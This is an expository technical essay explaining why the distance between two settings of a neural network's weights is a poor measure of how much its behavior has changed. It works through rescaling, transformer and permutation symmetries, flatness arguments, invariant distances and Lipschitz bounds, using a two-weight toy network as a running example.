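# Why distance between network weights is a poor measure of behavioral change

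## Networks that share a function but not their weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them little by little until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Parameter distance is the size of the difference between two settings of the weights. It is an unreliable measure of how much a model's behavior has changed since someone last examined it, because many settings, some of them far apart, can produce exactly the same function, and two settings that are close together can produce quite different ones. It still seems like an obvious choice because it can be computed from the weights alone, without test inputs or a decision about which behavior matters.

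θ is the full list of a network's parameters, and f(θ, x) is its output on an input x. The loss is a single number that grows as the outputs on some dataset move away from the right answers. The weight norm ‖θ‖ measures the overall size of the weights, usually as the square root of the sum of their squares (the Euclidean norm). The parameter distance between θ and θ′ is ‖θ − θ′‖, also usually Euclidean, though some authors use the largest change in any single weight. Function-space distance is the difference between the outputs f(θ, x) and f(θ′, x), averaged or maximized over a stated set of inputs.

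A function-preserving transformation is a change of weights that leaves the network's outputs unchanged on every possible input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the known ones, which they call functional symmetries, in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. This condition is stricter than keeping the loss constant. A common loss for classifiers depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so a change of weights that only moves probability among the wrong answers changes the outputs but not the loss. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) state in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that every functional symmetry is a loss symmetry, but the converse fails in general.

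### Rescaling a neuron

The easiest case to derive involves the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which turns a number z into max(0, z). A neuron in a hidden layer forms a weighted sum w·x + b of its inputs, where b is a constant called the bias, applies the ReLU, and passes the result on through an outgoing weight a. For any positive number c, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z), because multiplying by c never changes the sign of z. This property is positive homogeneity. It follows that

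(a/c)·max(0, c(w·x) + cb) = (a/c)·c·max(0, w·x + b) = a·max(0, w·x + b).

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. This is called a rescaling symmetry. The bias must be scaled too, or the point at which the neuron switches on would shift. Zhao and colleagues give a general rule for activations that satisfy σ(cz) = c^α·σ(z), as powers of z do, in which the outgoing weights are divided by c^α. Tanh doesn't have this property, and allows only flipping the signs of the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together.

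The two-weight network f(x) = v·max(0, ux) can compute the same function at distant settings of its weights (u, v). At (1, 1) it computes max(0, x), and at (100, 0.01) it computes 0.01·max(0, 100x), which is also max(0, x). The parameter distance between the two settings is √(99² + 0.99²), or about 99, and the weight norms are about 1.4 and 100, but the function-space distance is zero for any set of inputs. Adding 0.01 to v produces a parameter distance of 0.01 from either setting, but it raises the slope of the function by one percent at (1, 1) and doubles it at (100, 0.01).

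When u is positive, the toy network's output is uv·max(0, x), so every setting with u > 0 and uv = 1 computes the same function as (1, 1). These settings form one branch of a hyperbola in the plane of weights. That branch is the orbit of (1, 1), meaning the set of all weight settings reachable from it by a given family of function-preserving transformations. Orbits depend on which family is chosen. Under rescaling alone, (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie in different orbits because no positive factor turns one into the other, even though both compute the constant zero. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, describe the quotient space formed by treating each orbit as a single point.

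*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of rescaling. Neuron-wise rescaling gives each hidden neuron its own factor. Layer-wise rescaling, which the paper credits to Laurent Dinh and colleagues, multiplies all the weights of one layer by a single factor and divides those of another layer by it. It is the special case of neuron-wise rescaling in which all neurons in a layer share the same factor. A network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each has 3,000 independent factors under neuron-wise rescaling and three under layer-wise rescaling. A measure that is unaffected by layer-wise rescaling can easily change under neuron-wise rescaling. The paper's own flatness measure is an example, and it needs a preprocessing step to stay unchanged under every neuron-wise rescaling.

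Even in a network with one hidden layer, the weights can change in other ways without changing the function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the rest. One can split a neuron into two copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original weight, or insert two identical neurons with outgoing weights k and −k, which cancel however large k is. With these changes included, the two zero settings of the toy network, (1, 0) and (0, 1), belong to the same orbit. For ReLU networks, the paper gives an exact test of whether two settings share an orbit. The test groups neurons by the boundary at which they switch on or off and, within each group, adds up the outgoing weights, each multiplied by the length of the vector formed by the neuron's incoming weights and bias. Two networks share an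 orbit if and only if all these sums agree and the remaining linear part agrees too.

### Freedoms in a language model

Large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token (a word or part of a word) and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block adds its output to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. A block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Most current models don't use the ReLU, but their weights can still be changed in other ways that leave exactly the same function. Some of these changes allow much more freedom than rescaling each neuron by one factor.

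An attention head multiplies token vectors by a query matrix Q and a key matrix K. How strongly a token with vector x draws on a token with vector y then depends on the score xQKᵀyᵀ, in which Q and K appear only as the product QKᵀ. For any invertible matrix S,

(QS)(K(S⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = QSS⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ,

so one can replace Q by QS and K by K(S⁻¹)ᵀ without any effect on the outputs. The simplest choice of S is a plain number c, which multiplies the queries and divides the keys; this is the leading example of Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. The head also has a value matrix and an output matrix, which determine what it copies from one token to another. They too enter only as a product, and a second invertible matrix can pass between them. A head of dimension d therefore has 2d² free numbers.

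How much of this freedom a real model keeps depends on how it represents word order. The original transformer added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to the token vectors before attention, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leaves the freedom intact. Most recent models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which divides a head's d coordinates into d/2 planes and rotates the query and key vectors in each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position. This puts a rotation R, which depends on the distance between the two tokens, between Q and Kᵀ, so the substitution gives QSRS⁻¹Kᵀ. That equals QRKᵀ for every choice of Q and K only if S commutes with R. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives that the matrices that commute with R at every distance are those that rotate and scale each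 plane separately. Each plane has two free numbers, so the freedom falls from d² numbers per head to d, or from 16,384 to 128 when d = 128. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports the same reduction. Multiplying Q by a nonzero number and dividing K by it still works, and the value–output freedom is unchanged because RoPE rotates only queries and keys. Tran and colleagues also prove that, for all but a negligible set of weights, an attention layer with RoPE has no other freedoms except reordering its heads.

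Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. All heads in a group must then use the same S and the same T, where T is the matrix that passes between values and outputs. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that for generic weights, in a layer without RoPE, one S and one T per group account for all nearby weight settings that compute the same function. In a layer with 32 query heads of dimension 128, the S and T matrices have 1,048,576 free numbers under ordinary attention and 262,144 when the heads share keys and values in eight groups. Adding RoPE to the grouped layer leaves 132,096, nearly all of them in the T matrices.

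The same algebra applies to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model efficiently by adding a product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and training only B and A. Replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix M of matching size, leaves BA unchanged, so the sizes of B and A alone don't determine the size of the update.

The prevailing feed-forward design, according to *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025), is a gated block called SwiGLU. Each of its internal channels adds SiLU(g·x)·(p·x)·r to the output, where g, p and r are the channel's gate, up and down weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. As Kim points out, multiplying p by c and dividing r by c leaves the output unchanged. Rescaling the gate weights can't be offset in this way because SiLU is not positively homogeneous. Channels also can't be mixed like the coordinates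 inside an attention head, because the gate acts on each channel separately. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation at this point. An ungated block with a smooth activation does not allow even the up–down rescaling.

Weights that feed a batch normalization layer can be scaled up without changing any other weights to compensate. Batch normalization subtracts the mean of a neuron's input over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling the incoming weights doubles both, so the output stays the same except for the effect of a tiny constant that software adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Transformers usually use RMSNorm, which divides a token's whole vector by its root mean square. That vector is a sum of contributions from many blocks, so scaling one block's contribution changes the mixture. The scaling cancels only if everything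 that writes to the residual stream is scaled by the same factor, and even then only approximately, because of the small constant. Kim leaves out such near-symmetries because they are not exact.

Normalization still leaves two ways to change the weights while computing exactly the same function. First, RMSNorm ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain, and one can fold this gain into the matrices that read the result, as *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) does for the LLaMA 2 models. Second, RMSNorm without gains commutes with any rotation of the residual stream, so one can rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. *ARO* (2026) builds an optimizer on this property. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) explains that the entire network must share one rotation because each block adds its output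 to the unprocessed stream. Layer normalization, an older method that also subtracts the mean, allows only rotations that keep one direction fixed.

Finally, permutations can change a network's weights without changing its function. Two hidden neurons in a layer can be swapped along with all their weights, and so can two attention heads. In a gated block, each channel's gate, up and down weights must move together. Under grouped-query attention, a query head can swap places only with another head in its group, unless the whole group moves.

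| Freedom | Size | What shrinks it | Effect on the weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU rescaling | one factor per hidden neuron | absent for SiLU, GELU and tanh | no upper limit |
| Query–key matrix | d² per head | RoPE (to d per head); grouped queries | no upper limit |
| Value–output matrix | d² per head | grouped queries | no upper limit |
| Up–down rescaling | one factor per channel | the gate rules out mixing channels | no upper limit |
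| Scale before normalization | one factor per neuron (batch normalization) | shared residual stream; constant in the divisor | no upper limit |
| Rotation of the residual stream | one rotation per network | unequal gains, until shifted into the next matrices; layer normalization | none |
| Permutation | finitely many | grouped queries | none |

These freedoms are a small share of all parameters. Van Nierop counts 1.47 million redundant dimensions among the 117 million parameters of GPT-2, or 1.3 percent. For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA the count is 201 million, but it ignores RoPE, which that model uses. With RoPE about 118 million remain, under 0.2 percent. Even so, a single redundant direction can make parameter distance arbitrarily large without changing the function, provided the weights can move along it without limit. The toy network has only one such direction. Permutations and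 rotations preserve the weight norm, so they can never put two copies further apart than twice that norm. Whether training or deployment moves models far along the unlimited directions is an empirical question.

### Moving a point and renaming it

The literature uses terms for these operations loosely. Kim describes the query–key rescaling as a change of "parameter coordinates", and Petzka and colleagues call the rescaling of neurons a reparameterization. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) separates two operations that these terms conflate. A symmetry moves a point to a different point in the same weight space with the same loss. A change of coordinates moves no points, but relabels each point θ as ψ = φ(θ) in a second space and rewrites the loss L as L(φ⁻¹(ψ)), so each point keeps its loss.

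For positive weights, the logarithms s = ln u and t = ln v can also serve as coordinates for the toy network. The setting (1, 1) becomes (0, 0), and (100, 0.01) becomes (4.6, −4.6). The Euclidean distance between the two settings falls from 99 to 6.5, although the networks themselves have not changed. Kristiadi and colleagues remedy this by keeping track of the metric, the matrix G that converts small changes of coordinates into lengths. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old, G has to become (J⁻¹)ᵀGJ⁻¹. In the example, the squared length du² + dv² becomes u²ds² + v²dt², so a path between the two settings keeps its length.

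But this remedy doesn't address symmetries, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave to future work. Even with the metric correctly converted, (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) are still 99 apart in every coordinate system, although they compute the same function.

The confusion is understandable because a rescaling can also be read as a change of coordinates, with u′ = 100u and v′ = v/100. Unusually, this change leaves the form of the network's formula intact, v′·max(0, u′x), so the formula doesn't show which coordinates are in use. This can easily lead people to apply the ordinary Euclidean distance to the new coordinates, where the original squared distance is actually du′²/10,000 + 10,000·dv′². Kim's audits concern scores that people compute with the ordinary Euclidean distance whatever the coordinates, so describing a rescaling as a change of coordinates is harmless there. For parameter distance, it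 is better to think of a symmetry as a move from one point to another, since ‖θ − θ′‖ compares two points under the same metric.

### Joint and separate invariance

If ordinary distance is sensitive to rescaling, one can look for a distance that is not, and there are two standards to hold it to. Let g and h be rescalings, and let gθ be the weights that g produces from θ. A distance D is jointly invariant if rescaling both networks in the same way has no effect on it:

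D(gθ, gθ′) = D(θ, θ′).

It is separately invariant if each network may have a rescaling of its own:

D(gθ, hθ′) = D(θ, θ′), and therefore D(gθ, θ) = D(θ, θ) = 0.

Separate invariance implies joint invariance (take h = g), but the converse is false. Euclidean distance has neither. The toy settings (1, 1) and (1, 2) are 1 apart, but multiplying u by 100 and dividing v by 100 in both gives (100, 0.01) and (100, 0.02), which are 0.01 apart. For positive weights, |ln u − ln u′| + |ln v − ln v′| is jointly invariant, because a common factor c adds ln c to both ln u and ln u′ and subtracts it from both ln v and ln v′. It is not separately invariant, because it puts (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) 9.2 apart even though they compute the same function. The quantity |uv − u′v′| is separately invariant, since (cu)(v/c) = uv, and it is zero for that pair.

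Invariance always refers to a particular family of transformations. Euclidean distance is jointly invariant under permutations, because reordering both lists of weights in the same way only reorders the terms of a sum. It is not separately invariant, since reordering only one list can change the distance. The difference matters when someone compares a model with a later version of itself. A distance that is jointly invariant under rescaling is unaffected if a conversion tool has rescaled both versions identically, but it can be large if the tool has rescaled only one, even though every output is the same.

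## The argument that parameter distance by itself says nothing about behavior

This argument grew out of a dispute about generalization, how well a trained network performs on data it has not seen. A popular hypothesis held that networks generalize better when training ends at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, than at a sharp one, where they raise it steeply. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make its minimum arbitrarily sharp, by most definitions of sharpness, without changing any of its predictions.

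Dinh and colleagues were criticizing flatness, but their objection applies equally to parameter distance, because a flat minimum is defined as one where the loss changes little when the parameters move a short distance. If a step of a given length barely affects one copy of a network and ruins another, no one can tell from the length alone which has happened. Dinh and colleagues point out that someone who takes a step in parameter space wants to control the change in the mapping from inputs to outputs, and doesn't care about the parameters for their own sake.

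### Flat and sharp copies of the same network

The basic proofs concern a network with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases. Its first layer has n₁ weights θ₁, and its second has n₂ weights θ₂. Rescaling by α means multiplying θ₁ by a positive number α and dividing θ₂ by α. Dinh and colleagues work out how this affects the common definitions of flatness.

One definition of flatness, from Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, is the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays within some small ε of its value there. This volume is infinite for every minimum at which neither layer is entirely zero. Consider a small cube of weights around the minimum that lies inside the region. Rescaling by α turns the cube into a box whose points have the same losses as before, and multiplies its volume by α^(n₁−n₂). If the layers differ in size, a very large or very small α can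 make the volume arbitrarily large. With 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, n₁ − n₂ is 77,400, so doubling α multiplies the volume by 2^77,400. If the layers are the same size, the volume stays the same, but a large enough α moves the box entirely outside the original cube. Repeating this gives infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume, all in the same connected region of low loss. Since all these minima are infinitely flat by this definition, it can't be used to compare them.

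The toy network f(x) = v·max(0, ux) has one weight in each layer, so it belongs to the equal-size case. Let the loss be ½(uv − 1)², which penalizes the network for missing the target f(1) = 1. For positive u, the loss is below 0.005 wherever uv lies between 0.9 and 1.1, a strip between two hyperbolas. The strip has an area of about 0.46 between u = 1 and u = 10, and the same area over each further tenfold increase in u. But it narrows in the v direction, from a width of 0.2 at u = 1 to 0.002 at u = 100, where a tiny step in v is enough to leave it.

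Another common measure of sharpness is the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum, its largest eigenvalue tells how strongly the loss curves in the steepest direction. Rescaling by α divides the Hessian's entries for pairs of first-layer weights by α², multiplies those for pairs of second-layer weights by α², and leaves the mixed entries alone. Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has at least one positive entry on the diagonal. If that entry belongs to the first layer, a small enough α makes it as large as one likes, and if it belongs to the second layer, a large α does. So every such minimum has copies with an arbitrarily large Hessian norm. For the toy network at uv = 1, the Hessian is

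[ v²  1 ]
[ 1  u² ],

with eigenvalues 0 and u² + v². The zero belongs to the direction along the orbit, in which the loss doesn't change. The other eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01).

Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling the weights of a deep network can make many directions very steep. This answers a defender of flatness who might accept a few steep directions as long as the others are flat. In a network with K weight matrices, they divide all but the smallest matrix by a large number β and multiply the smallest by β^(K−1). If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest matrix has m weights, this can raise at least r − m eigenvalues above any chosen value. They suspect that in thin, deep networks this could be most of the eigenvalues.

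The measure closest to parameter distance is ε-sharpness, which is essentially the highest loss within distance ε of the minimum. If we shrink the first layer until its norm equals ε and enlarge the second to compensate, then setting the first layer to zero is a step of length ε that turns the network into a constant function. The ball of radius ε therefore contains a network whose loss is at least as high as that of the best constant guess. In the toy network at (100, 0.01), a step of only 0.01 sets v to zero. The loss never exceeds about 0.011 within 0.1 of (1, 1), but it reaches 50 within 0.1 of (100, 0.01). Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar construction for a version of ε-sharpness restricted to a random subspace around the minimum.

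These constructions use layer-wise rescaling. Yi, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks*, extend them to neuron-wise rescaling and state the general principle that if some rescaling changes a measure's value, two networks exist that agree on every input but differ on the measure. This follows directly, because the original network and its rescaled version are such a pair.

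Dinh and colleagues also argue that a change of coordinates can reshape the loss surface arbitrarily. This is a weaker objection to distance, because converting the metric to the new coordinates resolves it. The same conversion does not resolve the objection from symmetries, so the strongest form of the view relies on symmetries alone.

### Long steps without effect and short steps with large effects

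| | At (1, 1) | At (100, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 1.41 | 100 |
| f(1) | 1 | 1 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | about 10,000 |
| f(1) after adding 0.1 to v | 1.1 | 11 |
| f(1) after adding 0.1 to u | 1.1 | 1.001 |
| Highest loss within distance 0.1 | about 0.011 | about 50 |

Parameter distance can be large when behavior has not changed, as with the distance of about 99 between (1, 1) and (100, 0.01). It can also be the same for very different changes in behavior. Adding 0.1 to v moves the parameters the same distance from either setting, but it changes f(1) by 0.1 from (1, 1) and by 10 from (100, 0.01). In general, adding δ to v at the equivalent setting (c, 1/c) changes f(1) by cδ, so however short the step is, some choice of c makes it change the output by any given amount.

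The effect of a step also depends on its direction. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, split a small movement of the weights into a part along the orbit and a part perpendicular to it. They prove that only the perpendicular part affects the function to first order. Their result covers networks with one hidden layer, excluding special weight settings such as those with inactive or duplicate neurons. At (100, 0.01), the orbit runs almost exactly in the u direction, so adding 0.1 to u has little effect.

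Discarding the movement along the orbit and measuring what is left is not enough. At (100, 0.01), the step of 0.1 in v is almost perpendicular to the orbit, yet it has a hundred times the effect it has at (1, 1). Dong and Cheng avoid this problem by measuring how much the remaining movement changes the outputs on a finite set of inputs, without using the ordinary distance between weights.

The same problem affects guarantees that the output changes by at most a constant times the parameter distance. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, observe that if one network stays fixed and the other ranges over its rescaled copies, the ratio of parameter distance to output change has no upper limit. The toy settings (1, 1) and (1, 2) are 1 apart, and their outputs at x = 1 also differ by 1.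 Replacing (1, 1) with its copy (100, 0.01) raises the distance to about 99 but leaves the output difference at 1. The guarantee still holds, but it now allows an output change about 99 times larger than before. Rescaling both networks together, to (c, 1/c) and (c, 2/c), makes the distance 1/c, which can be any positive number depending on the choice of c.

Parameter distance does restrict behavior when combined with a limit on the size of the weights. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019) note in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks* that nearby weights produce nearby functions on any bounded set of inputs. How near the weights must be depends on how large they are. If no weight in the toy network exceeds R in size and no weight changes by more than δ, then f(1) changes by at most 2Rδ. For δ = 0.1, that is 0.22 when R is 1.1 and 20 when R is 100. The general guarantee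 that Gonon and colleagues quote for fully connected networks of L layers has a factor R^(L−1), where R limits the size of each layer's weight matrix. However, rescaling can push the limit on the weights as high as one likes.

### Taking the smallest distance over all copies

An obvious way to handle the many copies of each function, which Gonon and colleagues mention, is to search through the copies of both networks and report the smallest distance found. This distance is separately invariant because replacing either network with one of its copies doesn't change the set of candidates, so the misleading 99 disappears.

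With rescalings, however, the smallest distance between two orbits can be zero even when the functions differ. The settings (c, 1/c) and (c, 2/c) get arbitrarily close as c grows, although one function is twice the other. *Banach-like metrics and metrics of compact sets* (2007) gives compactness of the orbits as a general condition that rules this out. For sets of weights, compact means closed and bounded, and these hyperbolas are unbounded. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) proves that the smallest distance is a proper metric when the transformations preserve distances, as permutations and rotations do but rescalings don't.

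One can instead fix the copy of one network and search only the orbit of the other. From (1, 1), the nearest setting that computes 2·max(0, x) is (√2, √2), about 0.59 away. From (100, 0.01), the nearest is about 0.01 away. Copies of the reference network still get distance zero, but the distance to any other function depends on which copy is the reference. To get a guarantee about outputs, one can minimize the bound 2Rδ instead of the distance δ alone. For (c, 1/c) and (c, 2/c) with large c, the bound is 2c·(1/c) = 2, which stays above the true difference of 1.

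Another way is to convert every network to a standard form before measuring. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) go through the hidden layers in order, divide each neuron's incoming weights by their length, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. In the toy network this turns (u, v) into (1, uv). Both (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) become (1, 1), and (100, 0.11) becomes (1, 11). The distance between these two standard forms is 10, which equals the change in f(1). In larger networks, distance and output change do not match exactly. Pittorino and colleagues also normalize the last layer, because they care only about which class a classifier picks. This step would hide a change in the network's confidence, which matters to anyone interested in the outputs themselves.

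Standardizing the scales takes little computation, but finding the true smallest distance takes much more. In a network with one hidden layer, one can choose the best rescaling factor for each neuron separately. In a deeper network, a weight between two hidden neurons is multiplied by one neuron's factor and divided by the other's, so all the factors have to be chosen together. Finding the best permutation is harder still. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^55,109 ways to reorder the units of ResNet50, a common image classifier. With one hidden layer, finding the best order is a standard assignment problem with fast exact solutions. With more layers, each reordering affects both the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is then NP-hard, and that no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to come within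 a constant factor of the best match.

In practice, researchers use approximations. Ainsworth and colleagues reorder one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeat until nothing improves, which takes from seconds to a few minutes. Pittorino and colleagues make a single pass from the first layer upward. Their method almost surely detects when two networks differ only in the order of their hidden neurons, but it may overstate the smallest distance between networks that differ in other ways.

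Even an exact answer would not always reflect the difference in outputs. Berner and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

g(x₁, x₂) = k·max(0, kx₁) − k·max(0, kx₁ − x₂/k²).

If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, this function stays within 1/k of zero. But each neuron's contribution has a slope of about k², so every two-neuron network that computes the function must have at least one weight of k or more. For k = 100, any such network has a weight of at least 100, yet its outputs stay within 0.01 of those of the all-zero network. Berner and colleagues recover a link between weights and behavior by comparing slopes as well as outputs. They prove that, for restricted networks with one hidden layer, if two functions have similar slopes, some setting of the weights near the first network's computes the second function. The restrictions require each neuron's incoming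 and outgoing weights to be equally large, and exclude neurons with parallel or opposite incoming weights.

### The same test on internal representations

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) applies this test to measurements of a network's internals, changing the weights without changing the function and checking whether the measurement changes. It cites Dinh and colleagues as a close precedent. The paper examines parallel analysis, a method for estimating how many directions in a set of hidden vectors carry real structure. Parallel analysis compares the spread of the vectors along their main directions with the spread that remains after shuffling each coordinate separately. Rotating the residual stream leaves the original spread unchanged but alters the spread after shuffling, because shuffling depends on the choice of coordinates.

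Karasan applied five rotations to each of five small language models and adjusted the weights to compensate. On test prompts, the models chose the same tokens as before, and the log-probabilities of the answers changed by less than 0.0001. Yet the estimated number of directions changed for 79 percent of texts in the median comparison. Decisions about whether a retrieved text contained the evidence for an answer, which used this estimate, flipped in 26 percent of cases. Rerunning the analysis with a new random seed and no rotation flipped none of 1,200 decisions. Scores built from inner products between the hidden vectors changed by less than one ten-millionth and distinguished the two kinds of text about as well. Rotations can't stretch the weights as rescaling can, so this effect doesn't depend on extreme weights. How often the estimate changes may still depend on the kind of rotation, since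 Karasan used specially structured ones for four of the models.

Theiss and colleagues find both kinds of failure in a standard way of comparing representations, which measures how similar a network's hidden activity is for each pair of inputs. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged, but multiplies the neuron's contribution to these similarities by c². Among small ReLU networks trained on XOR and then enlarged, those with exactly the same function could have almost uncorrelated similarity patterns, and those with different functions could have highly correlated ones. Under certain conditions, choosing the network with the smallest weight norm among those that compute the same function removes this ambiguity.

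### What exists and what training finds

If a ReLU network has a hidden neuron with nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, it has copies that compute the same function with weights arbitrarily far from its own. If the neuron is active on some input, there are also copies in which an arbitrarily small change to the weights changes the output on that input by any chosen amount. So parameter distance cannot be a function of behavior alone. But the theorems prove only that these copies exist. They do not imply that training ever reaches them, or that distance is uninformative about the networks people train in practice.

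In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) prove that rescaling can make several norms of a layer's weight matrix arbitrarily large or small. They conclude that it would be unreasonable to expect such norms to predict a layer's quality, but the theorems don't establish this. A norm could take absurd values on rescaled copies that training never produces and still predict quality well among the networks that training does produce. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among the minima that standard training finds, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. Pittorino and colleagues say that bad minima exist but that people seldom observe them in practice.

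Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers independently and reordered the neurons of one to match the other. In some pairs, the loss then stayed low along the straight line between the two sets of weights. They also constructed low-loss weights that no reordering can connect in this way. They conclude that the connection comes from the training method rather than the architecture. Trained weights can therefore have regularities that weights in general lack, so distance might be a more reliable measure of behavioral change among them.

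Some evidence against distance comes from ordinary training runs and doesn't depend on artificial copies. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 fully connected ReLU networks to recognize handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of about 97 percent. They then reset one layer at a time to the values it had before training. For the third to fifth layers, many networks kept their accuracy, so undoing all the distance the layer had covered in training made little difference to performance. This was a substantial change to the weights, often moving one of the layer's weight statistics far outside the range typical of trained layers. However, a network can keep its accuracy and still give different outputs on some inputs, and the experiment doesn't involve rescaling.

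## The argument that parameter distance is usable for one fixed model

None of these results rules out using parameter distance on one particular model. Once a developer has tested and released a model, its weights are a fixed list of numbers in a file. This version is the reference model, from which people measure later changes. Anyone with the file can compute how large its weights are. The lopsided copies in Dinh and colleagues' theorems are other settings of the weights, and training in small gradient steps nearly preserves the balance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

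A defender of parameter distance can therefore concede that no distance means the same thing for every network, and claim only that for any one network, some distance is small enough to guarantee that its outputs barely change. This is true on any bounded set of inputs, because nearby weights produce nearby functions. In the toy network f(x) = v·max(0, ux), changing each weight by up to 0.048 from (1, 1) keeps f(1) within 0.1 of its original value. From (100, 0.01), which gives the same function, the limit is a little under 0.001. Either limit is usable if we know which weights the network has. For a large network, it is harder to compute such a limit and to get one that isn't too small to be useful.

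### A guarantee from the size of the weights

A Lipschitz bound is a guarantee that the output change is at most a constant times the weight change. For a fully connected ReLU network, Gonon and colleagues quote this one as their equation 2:

‖f(θ, x) − f(θ′, x)‖₁ ≤ (W‖x‖∞ + 1)·W·L²·R^(L−1)·‖θ − θ′‖∞.

The left side is the sum of the absolute changes in all the outputs. On the right, ‖θ − θ′‖∞ is the largest absolute change in any single weight, ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of the input, L is the number of weight matrices, and W is the width of the widest layer. R is at least 1 and is an upper bound on the operator norm of every weight matrix. A matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of a vector. If size means the sum of the absolute entries, the operator norm equals the largest sum of absolute weights in any column. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues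 (2022) give the bound in *Approximation speed of quantized vs. unquantized ReLU neural networks and beyond*. It requires the operator norms to be at most R in both networks, before and after the change.

Replacing the old matrices with the new ones one at a time shows where the factors come from. Suppose there are no biases and no weight changes by more than δ. The layers before matrix k multiply the signal's size by at most R^(k−1). Each column of matrix k has at most W entries, so replacing the matrix adds an error of at most Wδ times the size of the signal reaching it. The remaining layers multiply this error by at most R^(L−k), since a ReLU never enlarges a difference. Each of the L replacements therefore contributes at most W·δ·R^(L−1) times the size of the input, which is at most W‖x‖∞. The total is at most L·W²·R^(L−1)·‖x‖∞·δ. Biases make the signal grow a little more at each layer,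 which accounts for the second factor of L and the added 1.

For a network with W = 100, L = 3, R = 2 and inputs no larger than 1, the constant is 101 · 100 · 9 · 4 = 363,600. The output changes by at most 0.1 if no weight changes by more than 0.1/363,600, or about 0.000000275. Changes this small can raise a column sum by at most 0.0000275, so practically the same R applies to the updated network.

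This is a very strict limit. If the absolute weights in a column of 100 add up to at most 2, they average at most 0.02. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in deep learning, the smallest possible change to a weight near 0.02 is about 0.00012, more than 400 times what the guarantee allows. With 30 layers instead of three, the constant rises to about 5 quadrillion, which makes the limit much stricter.

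Some of this strictness is unavoidable. Gonon and colleagues also proved in 2022 that, for some pairs of networks, the output changes by at least a fixed constant times L·R^(L−1) times the weight change. So in the worst case, sensitivity to weight changes does grow with depth, and the number of bits needed to store each weight safely grows in proportion to the number of layers. It is not known whether the remaining factor of W·L can be removed. But a trained network may be far less sensitive than the worst network with the same W, L and R, and the formula doesn't account for that.

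### What a rescaling does to the guarantee

Suppose all three matrices in the example have norm 2. Multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the second layer's weights by 10 leaves the function the same but changes the norms to 20, 0.2 and 2, so R has to be 20. Because R is squared in the formula, the constant increases by a factor of 100 to 36,360,000, and the allowed weight change shrinks to 0.00000000275.

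Most of this hundredfold loss comes from using one R for every layer. In the argument without biases, a change in one layer is multiplied only by the norms of the other layers. Before the rescaling, these products are 2 · 2 = 4 for each layer, or 12 in total. Afterwards they are 0.4, 40 and 4, or 44.4 in total, so the constant rises only from 120,000 to 444,000. The remaining increase is real because the second layer now receives inputs ten times as large, so a given change in its weights has ten times the effect.

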